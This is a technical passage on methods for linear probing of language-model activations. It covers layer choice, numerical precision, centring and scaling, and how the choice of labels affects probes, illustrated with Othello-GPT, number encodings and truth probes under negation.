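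A spike in probe accuracy at a single layer of the residual stream is suspicious. The stream is a running sum, so information that is readable after block 14 should normally still be readable, if less clearly, after block 15. The output of an individual attention head is less constrained, but Aamir and Bin Adil still treated scattered successes among heads as noise. In Qwen2.5 3B, three heads passed a threshold corrected for testing all 576, but they were in layers 2, 29 and 35 of 36, and the best scored 0.706 against a threshold of 0.700. In the other models, the number of heads that passed roughly followed the strength of the signal in the residual stream. Moving the hook point to individual heads therefore didn't reveal a signal that wasn't found in the residual stream.

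A profile that stays at chance at every layer is the least informative, since a missing property, a bad prompt and a wrong token all produce it. But if the scores are identical to the last decimal at every layer, the code is almost certainly reading the same layer each time. Hooks created in a Python loop often cause this, because a function defined in the loop looks up the loop variable only when it runs, after the loop has finished.

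### Why the best layer moves

Papers often report the layer with the highest score, and later experiments read only that layer. Noël tested how stable this choice is by repeatedly resampling the items in published evaluation-awareness data and finding the best layer each time. The best layer moved across a median of 26% of the stack and a maximum of 83%, or about 7 and 23 layers in a 28-block model. Some models had the same best layer in every resample, while one had 11 different best layers.

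When the curve of AUROC against layer is nearly flat at its peak, sampling noise can change which layer scores highest. Suppose two layers have true AUROCs of 0.750 and 0.745, both measured on the same 200 positive and 200 negative items. Each measurement has a standard deviation of about 0.024, but their errors are correlated because they share the same items. If the correlation is 0.9, the difference between the measured scores has a standard deviation of $0.024\sqrt{2(1-0.9)}$, or about 0.011, and the worse layer scores higher roughly one time in three. With a dozen layers this close together, the highest-scoring layer is determined mostly by chance.

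Noël used this to question a 2026 study by Manek, which reported that the best layer's relative depth changes with model size. The depth may really change, but the position of the maximum is too noisy to show it. He recommends reporting how often each layer is the best. He also planned to recommend leaving out the embedding and the final layer, but dropped this after a test on new prompts didn't show whether leaving them out made comparisons between models better or worse.

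An unstable best layer does little harm if the layers near the top all score about the same, but a poor rule for choosing the layer does much more. Wang and colleagues compared seven rules on Llama 3.1 8B, probing for wrong answers at the last token. With the same activations, the best rule gave a mean AUROC of 0.725, while a rule based on how consistent the training gradients were gave 0.603. The baseline that used only the wording of the answers scored 0.620, so with the gradient rule the activations would have seemed to contain less information about wrong answers than the text.

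Their best rule needs no labels. At each layer it estimates the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the activations vary. For each activation it takes $\mu$, the distance to the second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to the nearest. In data of dimension $D$,

$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-D},$$

so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. The rule picks the first peak of this dimension over the layers and skips small peaks where the dimension is still rising. A later peak is often higher, but Wang and colleagues suspect that it reflects surface wording as the model prepares its next token.

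Picking the layer with the lowest validation loss did equally well on these question-answering datasets (0.725) and somewhat worse on summaries. Training and validating probes at all 32 layers took about 30 seconds, against 10 for the unsupervised rule, so there is little reason to probe only a few layers. Many experiments still do. Wang and colleagues describe one earlier study that tried layers 1, 6, 11 and so on up to 31. If a signal is readable at $w$ neighbouring layers, a randomly placed grid that samples every $s$ layers misses it with probability $1 - w/s$ (or never, if $w \geq s$). For example, a grid that samples every fifth layer has a 60% chance of missing a signal two layers wide.

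### Carrying a layer choice to another model

To choose the corresponding layer in a model with a different number of blocks, experimenters usually keep the relative depth $\ell/L$. Layer 12 of 28 is 43% of the way through, which corresponds to layer 34 of 80. Both counts have to follow the same convention, with the embedding at 0 and $L$ as the number of blocks.

Aamir and Bin Adil's results for eight models show when this works. They read the residual stream before each block, so their layer number is the number of blocks the stream has already passed through.

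| Model | Blocks | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 3 | 13% | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 23 | 82% | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 33 | 92% | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 19 | 68% | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 31 | 65% | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 13 | 81% | 0.569 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 15 | 54% | 0.655 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 24 | 75% | 0.710 |

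The relative depth of the best layer ranges from 13% to 92% across all eight models, but only from 65% to 75% in the three with an AUROC above 0.70. The range is probably narrower in those three because a strong signal has a real peak, whereas the maximum of a weak one can fall at any layer. Three models are too few to establish this, but the pattern suggests that relative depth is a reliable guide only when the original signal was clear.

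Relative depth can fail for other reasons too. Some early processing probably takes a fixed number of blocks rather than a fixed share. If a model takes about six blocks to assemble a long word from its pieces, as Busigin and Pinter found for Llama 2, then 15% depth is late enough in an 80-block model (layer 12) but too early in a 28-block one (layer 4). Pruning also shifts depths. Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama models by pruning the 8B model and retraining the result, so their layers may not match the 8B model's at the same relative depth.

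The best layer varies so much within a single model that it makes more sense to carry over a range of layers than a single one. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a range covering a quarter of the model's layers is about seven layers, with a new probe fitted at each. If the activations of all layers are already on disk, fitting a probe at every layer takes little more compute.

### Precision

A model's activations at a given layer can also vary with the numerical format. Most published models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant binary digits and so rounds each number by up to about 0.4%. Float16 keeps 11 digits but can't store anything above 65,504, and float32 keeps 24 digits.

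Rounding errors in different coordinates mostly cancel in a weighted sum, so a linear probe usually tolerates them. But rounding can erase a difference between classes in a coordinate with very large values. Between 512 and 1,024, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 4, so if one class has the value 1,000.5 and the other 1,001.5, both become 1,000. In float16, a large enough activation becomes infinite, which can make every average that includes it unusable.

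Averaging activations in bfloat16 can lose far more precision than the model's own rounding does. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a running total that adds 1 for each prompt stops at 256, and the mean over 500 prompts comes out at 0.51 instead of 1. Converting activations to float32 before averaging or fitting avoids this, although it can't restore digits that the model has already rounded away.

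The available measurements on activations are reassuring. Aamir and Bin Adil fitted the same direction on a CPU and a GPU in float32, their working precision, and the cosine similarity between the two results was 1.0000. Noël ran his models in bfloat16 and still reproduced three of four published scores to within 0.002 after he matched the token filter, line endings and truncation.

Quantised models store their weights in 8 bits or fewer, which changes the weights and so affects every later layer. It is safer to treat a quantised copy as a separate model, refitting the probe and comparing its score with that of the full-precision version on the same prompts before interpreting a null result.

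### Labels from generated text

Numerical precision has a larger effect on the text a model generates. The model produces one token at a time, and if two candidates are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one is selected. All the tokens after it may then differ.

Aamir and Bin Adil ran one model in float32, bfloat16 and float16. In each episode the model answered a factual question, the user objected, and another language model judged whether the answer had changed. The bfloat16 labels matched the float32 labels in 88.4% of episodes, and the float16 labels matched in 89.6%. They had required 95% agreement, so they ran the whole study in float32.

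These figures measure disagreement between labels, not activations, and rounding may not explain all of it. Float16 rounds eight times more finely than bfloat16, so it should have changed noticeably fewer labels, but the two figures are almost equal. The judge may have contributed to the disagreement, since its verdicts matched a human annotator's on only 81% of 200 episodes.

A label from a bfloat16 run is not wrong, either. It correctly describes what the model did in bfloat16. The problem arises when the experimenter combines labels from one precision with activations from another. If a random share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels then has the wrong class, and the classes are equal in size, the AUROC falls from $A$ to

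$$0.5 + (1-2\varepsilon)(A-0.5).$$

At the bfloat16 disagreement rate of $\varepsilon = 0.116$, a probe accuracy of 0.70 falls to 0.65. This drop is large enough to push a moderate signal below a threshold but too small to obscure a strong one.

Two programs can produce different results even at the same precision. Researchers often generate text with a fast engine that handles many prompts at once, then read activations with a slower one that supports hooks. Aamir and Bin Adil compared two such engines on Llama 3.1 8B, using identical weights in float32. The hooked engine fell into repetition loops in 13% of episodes, and the batched one in under 1%. Qwen2.5 7B showed no such problem. Because the engines failed the equivalence check, Aamir and Bin Adil used a single engine for each comparison that involved an intervention.

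For a probe on the response, the experimenter can keep the labels matched to the text by generating and labelling the response once, then passing its exact token ids to the engine that records the activations. This doesn't work for a probe on the end of the prompt that predicts what the model will do next. If the recording engine would have continued the prompt differently, the label describes behaviour that those activations would not have produced. The experimenter can measure the problem by generating about a hundred responses with both engines and counting how many labels change.

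## Centring and scaling the activations

The experimenter can fit a probe to the saved activations as they are, or first centre them by subtracting a mean, and perhaps rescale them. Centring makes no difference to the score for some methods, but for others, skipping it or subtracting the wrong mean can hide a clear signal.

### A large mean and a few huge coordinates

All the activations at a layer share a large common part, even when they come from unrelated texts. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged the activations of each vocabulary token over many texts and compared the length of the overall mean with the typical distance of a token's average from it. In GPT-2, the mean's length grew from 35 after the first block to 379 after the last, where the typical distance was 0.3 times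 that length. In Gemma 2 2B, this ratio stayed between 0.6 and 0.75 from layer 12 onwards.

If each activation is the mean $\mu$ plus an independent deviation of length $r\lVert\mu\rVert$, the cosine similarity between two of them is about

$$\frac{1}{1+r^2},$$

which is 0.92 for $r = 0.3$ and 0.67 for $r = 0.7$. Single activations vary more than averages over a token, so their cosines are lower than this, but still well above zero. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped activations of Pythia 160M into clusters and found an average cosine of 0.362 between the cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 after centring. The second figure is mostly arithmetic. Subtracting a set's own mean forces the average dot product between its members to just below zero, whatever the set looks like.

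A few coordinates are much larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found extreme values in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2 7B, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. In LLaMA2 13B, extreme values occurred only at the first token. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that certain coordinates in GPT-2 Medium were large at every position and largest at the first. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) distinguishes the two patterns, using "massive activations" for extreme values at particular tokens and "outlier dimensions" for coordinates that are extreme for most inputs.

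An outlier that appears at every token is part of the mean, so centring removes most of it. If the outlier appears only at the first token, leaving that token out of any average is enough.

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 current models. In 20 of them, at least one coordinate met the 2024 definition of a massive activation, which means its value was above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median of its own activation vector. The table gives values for one representative layer of each model.

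| Model | Largest value | Median size in the same vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13,248 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17,664 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 956 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,656 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 245,760 | 86.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 |

The Gemma 3 values would overflow in float16, and near 696,320 bfloat16 can store only multiples of 4,096. The scale of the activations depends more on the model's family than on its size, so a result from one family is weak evidence about another.

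Sources disagree about which tokens have these values. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) links them to the start of the text and to tokens with little meaning, such as the full stop, which many truth probes use. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds them at every token in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. They also appear abruptly at a particular layer, which *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) identifies as layer 4 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 7 in Qwen3 8B. A jump in a cosine score at such a layer may therefore be unrelated to the property being probed.

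### What subtracting a mean changes

Suppose the experimenter subtracts the same vector $c$ from every activation, in the training and the test set. The difference-in-means direction stays the same, and every score moves by the same amount:

$$(\mu^+ - c) - (\mu^- - c) = \theta, \qquad \theta^\top (x - c) = \theta^\top x - \theta^\top c .$$

The ranking of the sentences doesn't change, so the AUROC doesn't either. This holds for any $c$, however badly chosen.

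The same cancellation helps when two kinds of input have different means. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied models that generate both text and images. In these models, text and image activations lie in separate regions. They computed directions for concepts such as happy versus sad by averaging the differences within matched pairs. For many concepts, the directions from text pairs and image pairs were similar, because taking differences had cancelled each region's offset.

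Unlike AUROC, accuracy with a threshold of zero depends on the shared mean. Suppose $\theta$ has length 1, the shared mean has a component of 50 along it, and true sentences score 52 while false ones score 48. The AUROC is 1, but a rule that labels every positive score "true" gets half of a balanced test set wrong.

Centring also changes cosine similarity. Take an activation made up of a mean of length 100, noise of length 10 and a signal of 2 along $\theta$, all at right angles to one another. Its cosine with $\theta$ is

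$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{100^2 + 10^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.02 \quad\text{before centring,} \qquad \frac{2}{\sqrt{10^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.20 \quad\text{after.}$$

The signal is the same in both cases, but an experimenter who counts a cosine above 0.1 as evidence would record a null in the first and a finding in the second.

In this example the AUROC would hardly change, because all the raw activations have nearly the same length and dividing by it keeps their order. The order can change when the mean has a component along $\theta$. Suppose that component is 50 again, and a huge coordinate makes some activations 5% longer than others. The longer activations then have a cosine of 50/105 = 0.476 with $\theta$, instead of 50/100 = 0.500. That difference of 0.024 is larger than the 0.02 that the signal adds, so the cosine mostly measures length.

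Averaging over tokens makes raw cosines depend on the length of the text as well. In the model that *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) uses, each token's activation is a shared mean plus independent noise. Averaging keeps the mean and shrinks the noise, so the cosine between averages over $m$ and $n$ tokens is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\kappa/m)(1+\kappa/n)}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the squared length of one token's noise divided by that of the mean. With $\kappa = 1$, two single tokens have a cosine of 0.50, two 10-token averages 0.91 and two 100-token averages 0.99. Long responses then look more alike than short ones whatever they are about. Subtracting the shared mean brings the expected cosine to zero at every length.

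Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, fails more completely. Without centring, it finds the directions in which the activations are longest. In the example above, the mean accounts for 10,000 of a total squared length of 10,104, so the first component is almost exactly the mean and carries no information about the classes. The `PCA` class in scikit-learn subtracts the mean automatically, but `TruncatedSVD` and NumPy's `svd` do not.

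For logistic regression, the effect of centring depends on how the code treats the intercept $b$. If $b$ isn't penalised, it can absorb any shift in the activations, so the best fit makes the same predictions with or without centring. Centring can change the predictions if the code omits the intercept or penalises it, as scikit-learn's `liblinear` solver does. The default solver doesn't penalise the intercept, but a large mean can slow the solver so much that it reaches its iteration limit before finding the best fit. The only sign may be a convergence warning, which many scripts suppress.

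### When centring helped, and when it didn't

A 2025 experiment by Lindsey on Claude models, and its 2026 replication in 14 open models, show the cosine problem in practice. The experimenters prompt a model to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word, then measure the cosine between the activations and a vector for that word. In the replication, the results for Gemma 3 were very noisy until the experimenters subtracted the mean activation over 50 neutral prompts. This step was not necessary for the Qwen3 and Tulu 3 models. The neutral prompts contained only the copying task, so their mean held nothing about the word and subtracting it could not remove the signal.

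The size of Gemma 3's outliers is a likely reason. Chen and colleagues measured a peak for Gemma 3 4B about 14 times that for Qwen3 8B. But Qwen3 also has massive activations, so an experimenter can't tell from their presence alone whether centring will matter. The experimenter can find out by running the analysis with and without centring.

An improvement after centring can also mislead. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) gave Mistral 7B short descriptions of 169 groups of survey respondents, each defined by two attributes such as age and party, and tested whether the cosine distances between the groups' activations correlated with the differences between their real survey answers. The activations pointed in nearly the same direction, and subtracting their mean raised the correlation over all groups.

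| Groups compared | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| All 169 together | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

Centring lowered the correlation within each of the three attribute pairs Robbani tested. He concludes that it had only brought the different pairs onto a common scale, and he left it out. Results on mixed data therefore need to be broken down by kind of item before centring is credited with revealing a signal.

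Results on steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change a model's output, are similarly mixed. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found that subtracting the shared offset helped overall, but the size of the offset at a layer did not seem to predict how well centring worked there.

### Centring that removes the signal

The guarantee about AUROC requires the same $c$ for every activation. If the code subtracts each class's own mean, both class means become zero and the difference-in-means direction disappears. A linear probe can then find almost nothing that separates the classes.

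Few people would do this deliberately, but code that centres each file, batch or prompt condition separately has the same effect whenever each one contains a single class. The effect is milder when each contains both classes but the proportions differ between them. Suppose true sentences lie at +1 along $\theta$ and false ones at −1, with noise of standard deviation 1. The sentences come from two equally large sources, and the code centres each source on its own mean before pooling the scores.

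| Share of true sentences in the two sources | AUROC, one mean for both | AUROC, separate means |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.92 | 0.50 |

In the first row, subtracting a separate mean for each source is harmless and can help, because it removes any difference between the sources that a probe could use as a shortcut. In the other rows, each source's mean contains part of the signal, so balancing the classes within each source has to come before subtracting separate means.

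Centring a single test set on its own mean can also cause errors if the experimenter keeps the cut-off from training. If 90% of the test sentences are true, the test mean is +0.8, so centring moves the true sentences from +1 to +0.2 and the false ones from −1 to −1.8. The AUROC within the set is still 0.92, but accuracy falls from 84% to 62%. If the test set contains only deceptive responses, as a test of a monitor might, centring puts their average at the cut-off, and the monitor flags about half of them however strong the signal is.

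To avoid this, the experimenter can compute one mean on the training data, save it with the probe, and subtract it from everything the probe later scores. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the average of the class means instead of the average of all examples. This average doesn't depend on how many examples each class has, and with two classes it puts a difference-in-means cut-off of zero halfway between the class means.

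### Why contrast pairs need two means

One method subtracts two different means on purpose. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced, trains a truth probe without labels. It turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Writing $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probe's outputs on the two halves, it minimises the average of

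$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

A probe that outputs 1 for every "Yes" and 0 for every "No" has a loss of zero, even though its output doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) gives this as the reason for normalising the "Yes" and "No" activations separately. The code subtracts the mean of the "Yes" activations from each of them and divides by their standard deviation, then does the same for the "No" activations using their own mean and standard deviation.

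A small model shows what this removes. Let $q_i$ be the part of the activation that comes from question $i$, $f$ the effect of the answer word, and $k$ the effect of truth, with $y_i = 1$ if "Yes" is correct and $-1$ if "No" is. Then

$$x_i^+ = q_i + f + y_i k, \qquad x_i^- = q_i - f - y_i k .$$

After each half has lost its own mean, the difference within a pair is

$$\tilde x_i^+ - \tilde x_i^- = 2\,(y_i - \bar y)\,k .$$

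Subtracting the mean of each half removes the answer word $f$, because it is the same throughout that half. Truth remains, because each half contains both correct and incorrect answers. Subtracting the mean of each truth class would remove it. If "Yes" is correct for every question, $y_i - \bar y$ is zero and truth disappears even when subtracting the mean of each half, so the correct answer needs to vary across questions.

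The normalisation also keeps any other feature that changes sign within a pair and varies between questions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that CCS often finds some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated one of its tests with film reviews in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They added one random word, such as "banana", to half of the prompts and another, such as "shed", to the rest. A feature of the word alone would cancel between the two halves of a pair, because both contain the same word. But a model may also represent the combination of the word and the answer, which would add a term $w_i g$ to the "Yes" half and $-w_i g$ to the "No" half, where $w_i$ is 1 for "banana" and $-1$ for "shed". Both terms average to zero across the questions, so subtracting the mean of each half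 doesn't remove them.

Laurito and colleagues removed it by sorting the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If every prompt in a cluster has the same word, $w_i g$ is constant, and subtracting the cluster's mean removes it. They clustered the pairs by the average of their two halves, in which the answer word and truth both cancel, so the clustering could not sort the pairs by truth. On Mistral 7B, this raised accuracy from 0.53 to 0.77. A supervised logistic regression reached 0.94, so the 0.53 was a false null, and normalising by cluster closed about half of the gap between the two.

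### Scaling and the L2 penalty

The L2 penalty depends on the size of each weight but not on the scale of its coordinate. If a coordinate has standard deviation $s$, a weight of $1/s$ lets a change of one standard deviation move the score by 1, and adds $\lambda/s^2$ to the loss. This added term is $0.01\lambda$ for $s = 10$ and $100\lambda$ for $s = 0.1$. Under a strong penalty, the probe therefore relies on coordinates with large standard deviations and can miss a signal in those with small ones.

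Standardising puts the coordinates on the same scale, so that equal weights have equal effects. It replaces each coordinate $x_j$ with $(x_j - m_j)/s_j$, where $m_j$ and $s_j$ are that coordinate's mean and standard deviation in the training set. The belief probe in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses standardised activations, which matters because its penalty is strong.

Difference-in-means probes have no penalty, but one large coordinate can still make them fail. Suppose a coordinate unrelated to truth has a standard deviation of 80, about 1% of the peak value in Qwen2.5 1.5B. With 50 training sentences per class, its class means will typically differ by about $80\sqrt{2/50} = 16$ by chance. Suppose a second coordinate does encode truth, with class means 2 apart and a standard deviation of 1. The probe's direction is then (16, 2). On new sentences, the classes differ by only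 $2 \times 2 = 4$ in score, against noise of about $16 \times 80 = 1{,}280$, so the AUROC is 0.50. After standardising, it is 0.92, the same as for the second coordinate alone.

Centring would not have helped here, because the problem comes from the coordinate's variance, not its mean. Principal component analysis has the same problem. A coordinate with a variance of 6,400 outweighs 1,535 others with a variance of 1 each, so the first component is that coordinate even after centring.

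Standardising can amplify rounding error, because it enlarges every coordinate that barely varies. Near 7,968, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 32. If the underlying value varies by less than that, most of what remains after centring is rounding error, and standardising gives it as much weight as a real signal. An experimenter can test for this by dropping the largest coordinates and refitting. Adler and colleagues counted only 10 to 53 of these in each of five models, about 1% of the coordinates or less. The scores with and without them both belong in the write-up, since *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* finds that outlier dimensions in the last layer help models predict frequent words, so dropping them can remove real information.

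### Which mean to subtract

| Method | Does centring matter? | Mean to subtract | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with a fixed direction, scored by AUROC | No | Any, if it is the same for all activations | Add one random vector to every activation; the AUROC should not change |
| Dot product with a cut-off at zero | Yes | Average of the class means in training | Print the share of each class above the cut-off |
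| Cosine similarity | Yes | Neutral prompts, at the same layer and position | Cosines with unrelated directions should average near zero |
| Principal components | Yes | Training mean | The first component should not have a cosine near 1 or −1 with the raw mean |
| Logistic regression, unpenalised intercept | Not for the best fit, but it helps the solver | Training mean, then divide by the training standard deviation | Look for convergence warnings |
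| Logistic regression, no intercept or a penalised one | Yes | Training mean | Refit with an unpenalised intercept |
| Contrast-consistent search | Yes | A separate mean for each half of the pairs | A linear classifier should not be able to tell the halves apart |
| Scores pooled from several sources | Separate means can erase the signal | One training mean for all sources | Compare the class proportions and the AUROC in each source |

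## Labels, probe form and sample size

A probe can score at chance even when the saved activations contain the signal. The labels may divide the examples differently than the model does, the probe may have the wrong form, or there may be too few examples to fit it.

### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-documented case is Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move turns over at least one of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 20 million random games, each written only as a list of squares.

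The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained without the quarter of possible games that start with one of the four opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%. The legal moves depend on where the discs are, so it would be surprising if the network did not track the board.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Probes with one hidden layer did well, but linear probes did poorly, so the researchers concluded that any internal board "does not have a simple linear form".

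In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe and changed the labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). The "mine" discs are black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered moves.

| Experiment | Probe | Labels | Lowest error at any layer |
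|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Li and colleagues, network with random weights | One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 25.4% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

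A short derivation shows why the colour labels fail. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $s$ be $+1$ on odd moves and $-1$ on even ones. A disc is mine when $sc = +1$. If the network encodes ownership along a direction $a$, with unrelated variation $n$, then

$$x = s\,c\,a + n,$$
$$E[x \mid c=+1] - E[x \mid c=-1] = 2\,E[s]\,a = 0,$$

provided that odd and even moves are equally common and colour doesn't depend on the turn. A probe along $a$ ranks black above white on odd moves and below it on even ones, so the two halves cancel.

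Giving the linear probe access to the turn doesn't help. A disc is black when $sc$ and $s$ have the same sign, and only a non-linear probe can detect whether the signs match, as in the earlier example of true sentences marked by two features with matching signs.

The linear probe recovered almost no information about colour, even though its error was only 20.4%. About 53% of the squares are empty, and Li and colleagues note that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves. A probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would have an error of 47% / 2 = 23.5%. Scoring the occupied squares separately would have revealed the null result for colour.

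Fitting separate linear colour probes to odd and even moves would also have shown what was wrong. Within either half, colour and ownership are the same label up to a sign, so both probes should score well and point in nearly opposite directions. An experimenter with a null result can split the data by any variable that might reverse the label, such as who is speaking or whether a sentence contains a negation.

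Networks other than this small one also encode the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and used an unsupervised method to recover the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

### Numbers

The obvious probe for a number's size is a linear function, $a^\top x + b$. In earlier work, the outputs of such probes correlated with the number but seldom gave its exact value. The errors models make in sums led Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, to suspect a different encoding. When the answer is 833, a model is more likely to output 633 or 823 than 834.

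They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers from 1 to 2,000 and trained a separate probe for each digit, using the activation at the number's last token. Each probe is a linear map, but its target is a point on a circle instead of the digit $t$ itself:

$$t \mapsto \big(\cos(2\pi t/10),\; \sin(2\pi t/10)\big).$$

On this circle 9 is next to 0, and the angle of the probe's output gives the digit. On 200 held-out numbers, the probes got all the digits right 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral, averaged over layers from the third onwards. Probes that placed the whole number on a single circle of 2,000 points were right less than 1% of the time.

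A digit code can also explain why straight-line probes correlate with the number yet miss its value. Suppose a model stored the numbers from 0 to 999 only as three such circles, one for each digit. The best straight-line probe would correlate with the number at 0.80, but its typical error would be about 174. A researcher who counted only exact matches would record a null result.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, compared four probes on the input embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. Their models came from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. Each model has only one embedding per number, so they had to test the probes on numbers that were missing from the training set. The straight-line and logarithmic probes predict the value directly. The other two give every candidate number $i$ a score,

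$$\text{score}_i(x) = (W_{\text{out}}\, s_i)^\top (W_{\text{in}}\, x),$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are learned and $s_i$ is a fixed description of $i$, either its binary digits or its sines and cosines at many frequencies. The version with sines and cosines beat the other three and was nearly perfect on almost every model. It scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so the probe could not have produced the result by itself.

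This probe is also linear in $x$. As with Othello, changing the description of the target made the difference, and the probe did not need to be a more flexible function of the activation.

The exception was OLMo 2 32B, on which the sine-and-cosine probe did badly even though the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. Its embeddings may encode numbers in a form that none of the four probes fits, or later layers may compute the value from the token's identity. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks precise representations of numbers.

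A probe of the right form can still fail when the training text differs from the test text. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports this for number probes on Llama 3.2 1B. Probes trained on artificial maths prompts transferred poorly to ordinary sentences, while probes trained on ordinary sentences worked on both kinds of text.

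### Truth and negation

A truth probe can fail in the same way as the colour probe. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks on affirmative statements and tested them on statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On LLaMA 30B, the probes classified affirmative scientific facts with 81 to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer, and the negated versions with 37 to 41%. Levinstein and Herrmann inferred that the probes had learned something that merely correlates with truth in affirmative sentences.

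Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation of statement $j$ on topic $i$ as

$$x_{ij} \approx \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the topic's mean, $\tau$ is $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false statements, and $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative and $-1$ for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The direction $t_P$ reverses under negation, just as colour reverses with the turn in Othello.

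In affirmative statements, true and false differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$, and in negated ones by $2(t_G - t_P)$. If a probe learns the direction $t_G + t_P$ from affirmative statements, the gap between its scores for true and false negated statements is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)^\top (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2 .$$

Equal lengths give a null, and a longer $t_P$ gives a reversed ranking. Accuracies of 37 to 41% fit the second case.

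Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions on Llama 3 8B from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. On topics left out of the fit, $t_G$ had an AUROC close to 1 for both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ had one near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones.

The high accuracy on unseen topics came mostly from the balanced training data. Logistic regression fitted on the same mixture reached 94.6%, against 93.9% for a classifier built on the two-direction model. The two-direction classifier did better on role-play dialogues in which the language model sometimes lied, with 94% accuracy against 79%, although that test had only 104 clear-cut replies.

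Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements to the training data, but accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60%. They added just 550 negations to about 16,000 affirmative statements. In the two-direction model, the difference in means for that mixture is proportional to roughly $t_G + 0.93\,t_P$, almost the same as with no negations. Their probes were neural networks, so the formula applies only loosely. They also probed the last few layers of an older model, which may have lowered accuracy further.

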